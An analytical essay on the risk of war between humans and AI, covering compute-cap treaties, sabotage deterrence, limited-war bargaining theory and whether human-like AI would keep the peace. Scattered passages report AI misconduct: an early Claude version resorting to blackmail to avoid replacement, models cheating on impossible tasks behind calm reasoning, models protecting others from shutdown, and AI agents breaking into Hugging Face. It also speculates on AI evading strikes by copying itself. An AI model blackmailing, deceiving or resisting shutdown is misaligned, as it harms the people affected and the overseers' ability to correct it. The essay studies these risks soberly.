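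Others think AI will change society slowly even without a cap. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that powerful technologies change the world only as fast as people and organizations adopt them, which often takes decades, and longer where mistakes are dangerous. They would rather make society resilient than restrict who can build AI, because restrictions are hard to enforce and concentrate power.

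This is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon run power grids or armies, and an AI without control of such things would be weaker in a war. But an attacker doesn't have to wait for its target to adopt AI. The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed only an internet connection. AI companies are also the first to use their own models, so slow diffusion does little to delay the use of AI in AI research. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, finds good evidence that this research is moving rapidly toward full automation, but much less understanding of how far that would accelerate capabilities. The institute recommends preparing rules that would shift chips and staff to other work, such as new uses for existing AI, only if automated research crossed a danger threshold.

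### Checking another country's data centers

A national regulator can inspect companies to enforce a cap on AI capabilities and prosecute people who lie to inspectors. Enforcing the same cap between states requires a treaty and a way to detect projects that governments hide.

An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, by Andrea Miotti and a co-author, would ban the development of any AI system above an agreed amount of compute. A more detailed 2025 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and monitoring of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so unmonitored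 clusters would pose little immediate threat. Lifland names this draft as one possible model for a deal with China.

Inspectors would have to know where AI chips were and what they were being used for. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes two approaches: controlling the movement of AI hardware, and designing chips to help with monitoring or enforcement. Inspectors could track chips from the factory to registered data centers and look for unregistered data centers by monitoring construction and power use. At registered sites, they could compare the records of each training run with the chips' capacity and repeat parts of the run to check whether the records were accurate.

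Hidden sites get harder to find as the ceiling falls. About 290 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days while drawing less than half a megawatt, and a government could easily conceal them in an ordinary building. The treaty would therefore depend heavily on counting chips before anyone could hide them. The institute's draft also bans research that leads toward superintelligence, since better algorithms would undermine the ceiling. A few scientists working on a new idea are even harder to detect than a few hundred chips, so governments would need whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find them.

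Most methods of enforcing a cap are untested between rivals. Sastry and colleagues found in 2024 that some ways of governing compute were at the pilot stage while others still needed basic research, and *Pacing the Frontier* stated in July 2026 that the world lacked the tools to pace AI deliberately. Experience with export controls is not encouraging. Lau and colleagues report that Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. If the allegations are true, the United States had trouble tracking chips sold by an American company. The United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which may help in a crisis but doesn't let either side inspect anything.

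### A cap on one country

A limit that binds only one country changes the balance of power between countries. Suppose the United States would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war with a rival, and a cap on American AI alone would lower that to 30 percent. The drop exceeds Powell's threshold of 25 points for a war that destroys a fifth of the stakes, so the cap would give the United States a reason to attack its rival. Abandoning the cap would harm the United States far less than a war, so a one-sided cap is unlikely to last once it starts to matter.

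Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He would combine slower development at home with limits on chip exports and an attempt to coordinate with China. Lifland thinks safety would require many years of slower progress and that the American lead is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research at once, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume research as slowly as possible without falling behind.

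Racing ahead is also dangerous, because the rival then becomes the declining side. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines the fear that AI could give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way in every area of power indefinitely. It is far from clear that this is possible, since the United States would have to be safe from nuclear retaliation. But a rival that feared for its survival might attack first even if the fear was mistaken. Knowing that private companies were doing the work might not reassure the rival, since Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as a sign of American state power.

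Patell and Guest note that researchers disagree widely about how likely such a preventive war is. Powell's rule is one reason to doubt that it is likely, since a war between nuclear powers would destroy so much that only an enormous shift in power could justify it. Sabotaging a rival's data centers would destroy far less, so a much smaller shift might justify it. Powell's model assumes that fighting settles the dispute, so it applies only loosely to sabotage. Still, it suggests that two states might be drawn into small attacks that neither would have made if it had expected a large war to follow.

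### Enforcing a cap by threat

Some strategists want to use that temptation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that tried to gain AI dominance by itself would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and if necessary with strikes on its data centers. If every state expected this, none would try, and the threat would act as a cap without a treaty.

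The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than it looks. A nuclear attack is usually obvious, whereas a government would have to judge from outside how close a rival's AI project was to a dangerous lead, and could strike a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Sabotage also works best early and by surprise, so a government that waited to be certain might lose its chance. The target could protect its chips by moving them underground or spreading them out, but its rivals might take this as proof that it was seeking such a lead. Sabotage could then start a war among humans over a danger from AI that was still years away. The policy would be somewhat safer if the rivals agreed beforehand on which projects were off limits and could inspect them, but these arrangements would already amount to much of a treaty.

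Patell and Guest explore a less violent option, in which the United States would show that it did not intend to threaten other countries' survival, even if AI gave it the means. One way is to make a promise that would hurt the government if it broke it, for example by promising in public. But American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and the gains from dominance might be so large that an aggressive government would accept the harm. A government that is sincere today may also lose an election or change its mind as its power grows.

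Reassurance doesn't have to be perfect, though. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that decisive superiority is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would achieve it if so, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the rival. The rival's risk of being destroyed this way is 12.5 percent. If American promises cut the last probability to 25 percent, the risk falls to about 6 percent, which may be low enough to make waiting better than war. The promises might not have to last forever, because the rival may expect to catch up.

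Patell and Guest think the United States could also make aggression difficult or impossible for itself, through what they call foreclosure guarantees. The nearer-term measures they consider include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how AI models behave, and using hardware to keep AI from having certain capabilities. But a rival would need to confirm that the United States hadn't secretly trained another model without those rules, which requires the same access to chips and data centers as verifying a treaty cap.

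## Could a war with AI be kept limited?

If better tests and slower growth didn't prevent a war, the damage would depend on whether the two sides limited how they fought. In a total war, each side tries to disable the other completely, while in a limited war they leave some places, people or weapons out of the fighting, often because they want better terms in a later settlement. The United States and China fought a limited war in Korea, where they killed many of each other's soldiers but neither tried to conquer the other's territory.

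### Why each side might give up on restraint

Goldstein treats the choice between limited and total war as a game in which each side wants to do what the other does. Each cell of the table gives the humans' payoff, then the AI's.

| Humans' choice | AI fights a total war | AI fights a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| Total war | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| Limited war | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Both sides do best if both hold back, but a side that holds back alone gets nothing. If humans think the AI will hold back with probability q, a limited war is worth 0.4q to them, while a total war is worth 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q), or 0.1 + 0.2q. Holding back is better only if q is above one half. The same is true for the AI, so both sides may prefer a limited war but fight a total one because neither trusts the other enough.

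These payoffs are only illustrative, and the threshold depends on them. If the payoff for total war against a restrained enemy were 0.35 instead of 0.3, each side would have to be two-thirds sure that the other would hold back. If it were above 0.4, each side would want to break any limit, even if it trusted the other to keep it. A surprise cyberattack that disabled most of the enemy's forces might have a payoff that high. Good defenses lower the threshold. If the payoff for total war stayed at 0.3 but a side that held back alone could still get 0.05, each side would need to be only one-third sure.

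### Limits that nobody has to negotiate

Enemies often can't talk, or don't believe each other when they do. In *Bargaining, Communication, Limited War*, Schelling (1980) shows that people can still coordinate if one solution stands out enough that each expects the other to choose it. He calls such a solution a focal point.

In one of his experiments, players commanded opposing forces on a map. Each had to draw a boundary without communicating, and their troops would clash if the lines didn't match. Of the 22 players on one side, 14 drew the line exactly along a river, and most of those on the other side did the same. Among the players who avoided the river, only one of 56 possible pairings produced a match. The map also had several roads, which might have seemed just as suitable, but nothing indicated which one to choose.

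Extra information can make a focal point harder to find. When Schelling told players only their incomes and asked them to share a tax bill, most divided it in proportion to income. When he added details such as family size and spending habits, most divided it equally. This suggests that one crude limit might hold better in a war with AI than a long list of sensible ones.

Real wars have had similar limits. Schelling (2005), in *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, notes that the armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War didn't use gas, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. By the end of the 1950s, engineers could make nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs, and some military planners thought using the small ones should be acceptable. The limit still covered nuclear weapons of every size, partly because armies that had used any of them would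 have had no obvious place to stop. A coastline is a similarly clear limit, since an army that gives up half an island has no equally obvious line to defend.

These limits also grow stronger the longer they last. In 1964, President Johnson said that no country had used a nuclear weapon against another for 19 years. Schelling thinks this record itself made the decision to use one more serious, and he doesn't know whether the tradition could have recovered if someone had broken it early. The first war between humans and AI would have no such record.

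Limits are also easier to keep if each side can answer a violation in kind. In 1962 the American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed targeting an enemy's military forces and not its civilians, to give the enemy the strongest possible reason to spare American cities. That reason depends on the enemy having cities of its own that the United States could attack in return.

### What an AI enemy would lack

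Goldstein thinks a war with AI would lack most of the usual limits. A general-purpose AI can do civilian work or fight, so there may be no AI civilians for humans to spare in exchange for the safety of their own. There may be no AI prisoners to exchange. Armies sometimes leave farms and houses standing so that the enemy will spare theirs, but an AI may have no land. A ban on biological weapons would protect only humans. Computing clusters may stand inside cities, so humans couldn't attack the AI without killing people nearby.

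This probably exaggerates the difference. A nuclear bomb would destroy a data center as well as a city, and both sides need electricity. An agreement not to attack power stations would protect both hospitals and computing clusters. But cutting the power is one of the simplest ways to stop an AI, so humans would be giving up one of their best weapons.

An AI that relied on data centers would have a lot to lose in a war, even if it had no citizens. On March 1, 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran damaged three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain with drones. The Uptime Institute considers this the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*). The sites were still offline in September (Hindustan Times, *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*,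 2026).

### Separating civilian from military AI

One of Goldstein's proposals is to distinguish clearly between civilian and military AI. Humans could then spare civilian systems as long as AI spared human civilians.

Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* quotes Schelling's observation that even bitter enemies have usually respected white flags and emissaries, and have also shown restraint toward hospitals, ambulances and prisoners. But a hospital's protection depends on the enemy believing that it is used only as a hospital.

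The Amazon strikes show that an enemy may not believe military and civilian computing are separate. The Indian Express' *Iran strikes AWS infra* notes that data centers had once seemed neutral. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they attacked the Bahrain site because it handled work for the American military. Amazon declined to comment on that claim. An Air Force contractor told reporters that the Pentagon's classified data was in separate facilities in the United States, though the strikes might have affected some less sensitive data. Partial separation evidently wasn't enough to protect the Bahrain site.

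The distinction between civilian and military systems would be even harder to maintain with AI, because the same system that schedules deliveries could also plan an attack. Labeling software as civilian would mean little, so civilian systems would have to run on separate chips with no connection to weapons, and inspectors from both sides would need to check them. Governments would have to pay for duplicate data centers and stop using the best commercial models for defense. They would also be creating AI specifically for fighting, and misalignment would be most dangerous in those systems.

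The arrangement also depends on military AI systems caring what happens to civilian ones. This is possible, since some models have tried to save others from shutdown. But an AI interested only in its own goal would lose nothing it valued if humans destroyed a million AI systems that schedule deliveries. It might also hide its forces among civilian systems, which would give humans a reason to attack them all.

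### Moving data centers away from people

Goldstein points out the danger of having data centers in cities but doesn't propose moving them. If they were far from homes, humans could attack an AI without killing many people, and the AI could defend its computers without fighting in the streets.

Cold War strategists similarly hoped that nuclear attacks on missile bases would kill few civilians and that the war would stay limited. Scientific American's *Limited Nuclear War* questioned both assumptions. A map with the article showed how fallout from attacks on American missile bases might spread in typical March winds. Nobody has tested the idea in a war.

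Bombing a remote data center with conventional weapons would cause no fallout, but it could still disrupt services that people far away depend on. The strikes on Amazon's data centers disrupted several large banks in the Emirates, as well as payment companies and a ride-sharing service. These customers would have lost service even if the buildings had been in an empty desert. Distance would protect people from explosions, but hospitals and banks would also need computers that didn't depend on the same sites to keep operating.

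A more serious problem is that limiting the damage from war makes starting one more tempting. In Goldstein's game, a total war leaves 0.2 of the original pot and a limited war leaves 0.8. The room for a peaceful deal equals what a war would destroy, so it shrinks from 0.8 to 0.2 if both sides expect the war to stay limited. A smaller disagreement about who would win could then rule out a deal.

Limits may still be worth having. A limited war destroys a quarter as much as a total one, so if the limits held, they would have to make war more than four times as likely to increase the average loss. But if one limited war in three turned into a total war, the average war would destroy half as much as a total one, and doubling the chance of war would cancel the benefit.

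Experience in the Gulf also suggests that attacks on data centers can become routine. In July, Iran said it had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). i24NEWS's *Iran threatens to target US companies’ data centers if war resumes* (2026) reported that in November, Iran's top security official said the country would target AI facilities under construction in the Middle East if the war resumed. If there was an unwritten rule against such attacks, it is already much weaker.

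### A territory for AI

Goldstein also suggests giving AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. If the two sides did fight, they could then fight over a border instead of over everything.

Borders have restrained enemies even in bloody wars. The United States never bombed airbases in China during the Korean War. Schelling describes how Chinese aircraft from Manchuria touched down at North Korean airstrips before attacking American forces, so that their missions would officially start in Korea. The stop was an absurd formality, but both sides understood that the border was the limit.

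Antarctica has had no military bases or weapons tests for more than six decades, under a treaty that twelve countries signed in 1959. But the treaty keeps armed rivals out of a place where few people live and there has been little to fight over. Giving the continent to one of the rivals would do almost the opposite, and the seven countries that claim parts of it would have to agree.

A secure territory with its own power plants, robots and chip factories would also give a possible enemy a base. Suppose it raised the AI's chance of winning a war from 30 to 60 percent. That 30-point increase exceeds Powell's 25-point threshold, so humans would have a reason to destroy the base before the AI finished building it. The increase would be smaller if the AI had to import its chips and fuel, because humans could cut off supplies.

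The AI might see the offer as a trap. If all its computers were in one place, humans could destroy them in a single attack, which would increase the advantage of striking first. A prudent AI would keep copies elsewhere, but then the war would not stay within the border.

Distance might not help much either. Armies usually get weaker as they move farther from home, which is one reason countries on different continents can feel fairly safe from each other, but cyberattacks don't weaken with distance. The two sides could therefore continue to attack each other's networks even if an Antarctic border kept their missiles and robots apart.

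### Szilard's price lists

Where there is no obvious limit, two enemies might create one by announcing it. One of Schelling's experiments offers some support for this. A person who had lost $16 and the person who found it had to agree on a reward without talking. All 15 players followed a mediator's suggestion of $5, though it had no authority behind it. But in a later book that Goldstein quotes, Schelling wrote that people mostly recognize the limits of war rather than invent them.

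Goldstein takes his version from the physicist Leo Szilard, who in 1955 proposed publishing the penalties for military actions in advance. In *The Effect of the Atomic Stalemate*, a draft from that December, Szilard argued that threatening massive retaliation would deter nobody because it meant threatening "murder and suicide". He argued that threatening a declared and strictly limited use of bombers would be more believable.

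A later draft, Szilard's *On the Possibility of a Pax Russo-Americana in a Stable Atomic Stalemate* (1958), gives an example. Russia and America support opposite sides in a war between Turkey and Syria. Russia warns that if America uses atomic weapons there, Russia will destroy one of ten listed American cities, after four weeks' notice so that everyone can leave. Russia says it will then accept the loss of one of its own cities of the same size.

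America might threaten to destroy two Russian cities for every one it lost. But if Russia always responded by equalizing the losses, the exchange would continue until both countries had lost all their cities. No sane government would carry out such a threat, so Russia could ignore it. If America instead destroyed one city for each one it lost, both sides would have a natural place to stop.

No nuclear power adopted the scheme, but Szilard imagined its results in a short story, *The Voice of the Dolphins* (1961). In the story, a poll finds that if Russia destroyed Rochester, New York, 85 percent of Americans with an opinion would destroy only one Russian city in return, because the next American city destroyed might be their own. The cities on Russia's list form the most powerful lobby in Washington's history, and America withdraws its troops from the Middle East. Critics warn that Russia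 can now get whatever it wants by threatening a few cities. They turn out to be wrong, but only because Szilard chose that outcome.

Iran has come close to publishing a real price list. After an Israeli attack on a bank branch in Tehran, it declared American and Israeli banks in the region targets, according to The New Republic's *Iran to Target Tech Companies Like Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. The Revolutionary Guards later threatened to destroy American technology companies' facilities "in return for each assassination" of an Iranian leader. Ada Derana's *Iran threatens to target American tech firms if more leaders are killed* (2026) reports that the Guards also told employees and nearby residents to leave, much as Szilard had recommended.

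*An Amazon data center in Bahrain destroyed* (Williams, 2026) describes the July missile strike as a reported response to American attacks on civilian infrastructure at Darkhovin, in Iran. The exchange was not an encouraging example of limited war. Unlike Szilard's cities, the targets were of different kinds, and the two sides had no agreed way to compare the losses. Retaliation also served as a justification for attacking each new kind of target.

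Agreeing on which losses are equal would be harder in a war with AI than in a war between humans. Goldstein suggests matching each human city with a computing cluster. Losing a cluster would hurt an AI, since replacing the hardware could take months or years. But with four weeks' notice, an AI could copy its software elsewhere, while the residents of an evacuated city would still lose their homes, so few people would accept the two losses as equal.

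An AI might also accept the penalty if it gained more than it lost. For example, destroying a city might let it gain 10 percent more computing power, while the listed penalty was the loss of a cluster with 4 percent of its current computing power. Humans could raise the penalty to three clusters per city, but they would give up the simplicity of one for one, and the AI might respond with its own ratio. An elected government would also have to publish what it would accept in exchange for the loss of a city such as Rochester.

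### Can software respect a border?

All these limits seem pointless against an AI, because it can copy itself to another continent and, unlike a soldier, be in both places at once.

Hardware is harder to move than software. After the March strikes, Amazon advised its customers to move their work to other regions, and they could do so before the buildings were repaired. The damaged hardware stayed where it was. A copy of an AI can't run without chips, and the largest models need many specialized ones. Limits on where an AI may use chips are therefore more realistic than limits on where its software may be.

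Even so, a small violation could do serious damage. If an AI had 100,000 chips inside its territory and 1,000 stolen ones outside, it could run only 1 percent as many copies outside as inside. That might still be enough for a major attack, since only about 700 agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

Small violations would also be hard to detect. The rules in Korea concerned airfields and aircraft, which each side could watch, but an AI running on rented servers may look like any other customer. In Goldstein's game, humans hold back only while they think the AI is more likely than not to do the same, and they would struggle to stay that confident if any unexplained network failure might be a secret attack.

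It might be better to limit what the two sides attack, wherever the attack comes from. Both would notice if a hospital lost power, and a rule against attacking hospitals is simple enough to serve as a focal point. But they would still have to work out who caused the blackout. It could be a criminal gang or another AI, so an AI that had kept the rule might be punished for an attack it didn't make.

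## Would AI designed to resemble humans be less likely to fight them?

Goldstein hopes that building AI to resemble people could avoid many of these difficulties. Goldstein thinks the habits that keep most human disputes peaceful depend on a culture that evolved over a long time, while engineers will design AI agents from scratch with no particular knowledge of history. An AI could reason very well and still lack whatever makes those habits work.

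AI could resemble people in its reasoning, its motives or its body, and the case for peace is different for each.

| What AI would share with people | How this might help keep the peace | How developers could build it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Both sides judge the odds of a war alike and notice the same landmarks | Train AI on records of human choices |
| Motives and social instincts | Each side can tell what the other wants, fears and resents | Train AI on human writing, or copy the workings of a brain |
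| Bodies | Each side can hurt the other in comparable ways, so both gain from limits | Put AI in robots, perhaps with biological parts |

Likeness is not enough to prevent war, since every war so far has been between humans. Cultural likeness doesn't seem to help states much either. In *Is There a Clash of Civilizations?*, Giacomo Chiozza (2002) studied conflicts from 1946 to 1997 and found that states from different civilizations were no more likely to fight each other than states from the same one. Goldstein only needs the weaker claim that war between very different minds would be even more likely, but there are no historical cases to test it on.

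### Judging the odds alike

Sharing a way of reasoning helps only if it leads both sides to the same answer, and some human habits, such as overconfidence, lead them to different ones. Suppose humans and an AI are equally strong, and they can't reach a deal if their estimates of each side's chance of winning differ by more than 25 percentage points. If humans overrate their own chances by 15 points and the AI judges accurately, a deal is still possible. If the AI has also learned to overrate its own chances by 15 points, the estimates differ by 30 points and a deal is impossible.

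Today's models don't reason much like people. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviews fifteen studies of language models in strategic games. The models were mostly fairer or more cooperative than people, or closer to what game theory recommends. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 percent of the time and people 37 percent. Many of the studies used old models and compared them with published results instead of with people playing the same game. The modern models that Kundu and colleagues tested defected essentially every time, so the pattern hasn't lasted.

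In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Teo notes that people often reject offers below about 30 percent, although accepting would make them richer. An AI with the same sense of fairness could be hard to make peace with. If it had a 10 percent chance of winning a war that destroyed a fifth of the stakes, it could expect to get 8 percent of them by fighting, and humans would give it up to 28 percent to avoid war. An AI that refused anything below 30 percent would reject every deal humans were willing to offer. People might also refuse such deals if they were the weaker side. However, players who reject a few dollars in a laboratory because the split is unfair might not fight a war for the same reason.

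Attitudes to risk matter too, because the case for peace assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 language models and 360 Americans the same choices between pairs of gambles, described either by their odds or by a list of past results. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the closest to people among the leading models, but its choices had a correlation of only 0.42 with theirs. Models trained to reason at length, such as GPT-5.1, chose almost exactly like a player who maximizes average winnings, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. People's choices had a correlation of 0.14 with that player's, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend not to maximize average winnings.

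Training in mathematical reasoning seemed to account for most of the difference between the models. If so, developers may be making AI less like people in this respect just by making it more capable.

Other experiments complicate this. According to prospect theory, people accept more risk to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, found that the theory often predicted the risks that models took, including models that reason at length, though a lot depended on the scenario. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that some models were more cautious than people and others bolder. All the models exaggerated the probability of likely events more than people did.

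Whether a human attitude to risk would help depends on which side expects to lose. Suppose humans hold 0.8 of the pot and an AI holds 0.2, each has an even chance of winning, and war would destroy a fifth of the pot. Suppose also that humans feel losses and gains in proportion to their square roots, a crude version of prospect theory. Victory would leave humans with the 0.8 they have now, and defeat would cost them all of it. Their average felt loss from war is 0.5 × √0.8, or about 0.45, the same as from a certain loss of 0.2. They would therefore fight rather than accept less than 0.6, though war would leave them with only 0.4 on average.

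An AI that maximized its average winnings would hold out for 0.4, which would rule out a deal. An AI with the human attitude to risk would see the war mainly as a chance to gain, so it would be more cautious and settle for about 0.23. In this case, resembling humans makes war less likely. But the same attitude would make an AI more willing to gamble when it faced a loss, such as being shut down.

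### Seeing the same landmarks

Enemies who can't negotiate need to recognize the same obvious places to stop. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Players choose from a short list and score only if their partner chooses the same thing. In the main tests, each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in different orders.

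In one question, the options were champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People overwhelmingly chose money, and any two people would make the same choice about 87 percent of the time. The models most often chose chocolate and matched one another about 54 percent of the time. When the options were the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people tended to choose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number.

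Either answer works if everyone chooses it, so the important test is how well people and models coordinate with each other. On a coordination scale where random choice scores 1, people alone scored 1.85 in Amsterdam and 2.18 in Nottingham. Mixing in answers from OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B lowered the score by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham.

This probably exaggerates the problem, because the researchers had told the model that its partner was another language model. When they told it the partner was a person from the same city, the loss fell to 0.09 in Amsterdam and 0.49 in Nottingham. Longer reasoning didn't help. When told to think like someone from Nottingham and reason at length, the model often chose 1978, the year the local football club won the league.

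Spatial landmarks worked better. In another game, two players silently divide discs on a board, and both lose points over any disc they assign differently. GPT-oss-120B played much like a program that gives each disc to the nearer player. A person and the model together earned about 61 points, compared with about 51 for two people. This is encouraging for limits such as borders and coastlines, but less so for limits that depend on local custom. It also suggests that AI can learn some human landmarks without a human mind.

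### Copying how people choose

Developers could also train AI to choose as people do. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a Meta language model further trained on 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than specialized psychological models in all but one of the experiments compared. In four economic games, it predicted people's responses with 64 percent accuracy but an artificial player's with only 35 percent. People in the original study were also worse at predicting the artificial player.

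That weakness supports Goldstein's proposal. If people find machines harder to predict than other people, a more human-like AI might surprise them less. But an AI doesn't have to resemble people to predict them. It can study their behavior, as CICERO did well enough to win at Diplomacy, and it could use what it learned to defeat people as well as bargain with them. So this likeness would help humans understand AI more than the reverse.

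### Human motives, including the bad ones

Language models already have human traits that nobody deliberately gave them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) traces these traits to how the models are trained. A model first learns to predict text, most of it written by humans, and to do this well it must simulate the people and characters in it. Later training selects and refines one character, a helpful assistant. This would explain why models trained to write insecure code have also expressed a wish to harm people. Someone who sabotages code is more likely than average to be malicious in other ways, so the model takes on that broader malice too.

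If this account is right, researchers might find it easier to work out what a hostile AI wanted. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behavior to come from human traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment, not from alien drives, and they think researchers could look for those traits inside a model. But the same traits have helped to start human wars. An AI that resented its treatment might sabotage its developer out of revenge, a motive that a mind with no sense of insult would not have. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend generally treating the assistant as if it had moral status, whether or not it does.

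Experiments with Claude Sonnet 4.5 show how emotions, or something that works like them, can make a model more dangerous. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) identifies patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to 171 words for emotions. In one test, an early version learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Across a set of similar tests, it resorted to blackmail 22 percent of the time. The rate rose when researchers strengthened the pattern for "desperate" and fell when they strengthened the one for "calm". Anthropic says the released version rarely behaves this way.

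Moderate anger made blackmail more common, but at high levels of anger the AI told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. The bargaining model assumes that each side pursues its interests sensibly, and an AI with a human temper might not. Some human feelings are useful restraints, though, since blackmail also increased when the researchers weakened the pattern for "nervous".

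Developers would therefore want to copy human motives selectively. Marks and colleagues suggest adding stories about admirable AI to the training data, and cite research in which adding more descriptions of good AI behavior made models behave better. They would like the stories to show AI characters who are comfortable being switched off, being modified and having no lasting memory. Few people would be comfortable with any of these. The safest human-like AI would differ most from people in its attitude to shutdown, because shutdown is one of the things it would be most likely to fight over.

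### Bodies and copied brains

Goldstein suggests that if AI had physical or even partly biological bodies, both sides would risk bodily harm in a war. An AI with living tissue would have its own reason to want a ban on biological weapons.

Having a body does little to deter an AI from war if its mind is also stored elsewhere. If an enemy destroys the body, the AI loses only some equipment, while a human soldier who is killed loses everything. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has described an alternative, which he calls mortal computation, in which what a system learns depends on the quirks of its particular hardware and is lost when that hardware fails. Such an AI would have more to lose by fighting. But developers could no longer train a model once and run a million copies of it, so few would choose this design to reduce the risk of war.

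Bodies also make AI stronger. Robots that could repair power lines and guard data centers would remove some of the ways humans can now hurt AI or withhold help from it. If AI's chances of winning a war rose quickly enough as a result, humans could have a reason to strike first.

The most thorough way to copy human motives would be whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as a computer program. Today's neural networks are not a direct step toward this because, as *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out, they differ fundamentally from biological ones. In 2024 researchers published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a map alone doesn't show how the connections change as a brain learns.

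An emulated person might remember a human childhood and love particular humans, which no training method can guarantee. But it could copy itself and run faster than a living brain, so its power might grow as suddenly as any other AI's. People would probably find it harder to justify switching it off, and it might fear death as much as they do.

### The Turing trap

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson gives an economic reason not to make AI too human. An AI that imitates people can replace them, while one that does things people can't do makes their work more valuable. Brynjolfsson, whom Mohseni quotes, argues that people who remain indispensable "retain bargaining power in labor markets and in political decision-making".

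The same reasoning applies to war. In the earlier example, an AI with a 90 percent chance of winning expected 0.72 from war and would leave humans at most 28 percent. If the AI also relies on work that only humans can do, and losing that work would take away a quarter of what it won, it expects only 0.54 from war and humans can keep up to 46 percent. An AI that could do the work itself would have no reason to offer them the extra 18 points. Mohseni notes that partnerships between species often break down in a similar way once one partner stops needing the other.

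This objection applies much more to copying human abilities than to copying human motives. An AI could care about fairness without being able to fix a power line. But many companies are already trying to build AI that can do nearly all human work, with or without a human personality, so giving AI a less human character would not restore people's leverage.

### The case for AI that is unlike a person

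Some developers would rather make AI seem less like a person. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued in *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025) that AI that merely seems conscious will convince many users that it is. He expects them to campaign for its rights and even citizenship, and wants companies to avoid designs that make AI seem conscious. Anthropic also warns that attributing human emotions to language models can lead to misplaced trust or over-attachment.

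People's attachment to AI could prevent some wars, because people don't readily attack something they love. It might also weaken the contempt for AI that Goldstein fears. But it could lead people to give AI control they should have kept, or to ignore signs that the AI was preparing to harm them. It could also divide humans if some sided with the AI.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would go further and remove the AI's goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions about it, with accurate estimates of its own uncertainty, but would not act to bring anything about. If it worked, there would be no adversary to bargain with and no need for shared landmarks. Giving AI human-like ambitions and loyalties would remove that protection.

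However, many customers want AI that acts. Someone could also turn a system that only answers questions into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers. Bengio suggests using Scientist AI to check the actions of more agentic systems and block any that are dangerous. This seems more realistic than hoping that nobody builds agents, but someone would still have to decide how human those agents should be.

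It may also be hard to make a model less human after training it on human writing. Developers could train it to say that it has no emotions, but Marks and colleagues think it might then learn to play a character who has emotions and lies about them. When Anthropic researchers strengthened the "desperate" pattern during programming tasks that were impossible to do honestly, the model cheated more, yet its written reasoning sometimes stayed calm and methodical. Suppressing the outward signs of emotion could therefore leave people with less warning of such behavior.

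### Likeness on the surface

A model can also seem more human than it is. Marks and colleagues describe a Claude model that, while running a vending machine business, promised to deliver products in person and said it was wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Few customers would believe that, but an AI that talks convincingly about fear or loyalty could mislead people in more serious ways. People might expect it to surrender when a person would, or threaten it with losses it didn't care about.

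Matching human behavior in experiments doesn't show that an AI thinks like a human. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* argues that a system that thinks and one that doesn't could look identical if researchers compared only their outputs. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) similarly argues that Centaur models behavior without cognition. Whether an AI thinks may not matter for keeping the peace, as long as it keeps behaving as people expect. But a war would be unlike anything in a psychology experiment, and two systems that make the same choices for different reasons may choose differently when the situation changes.

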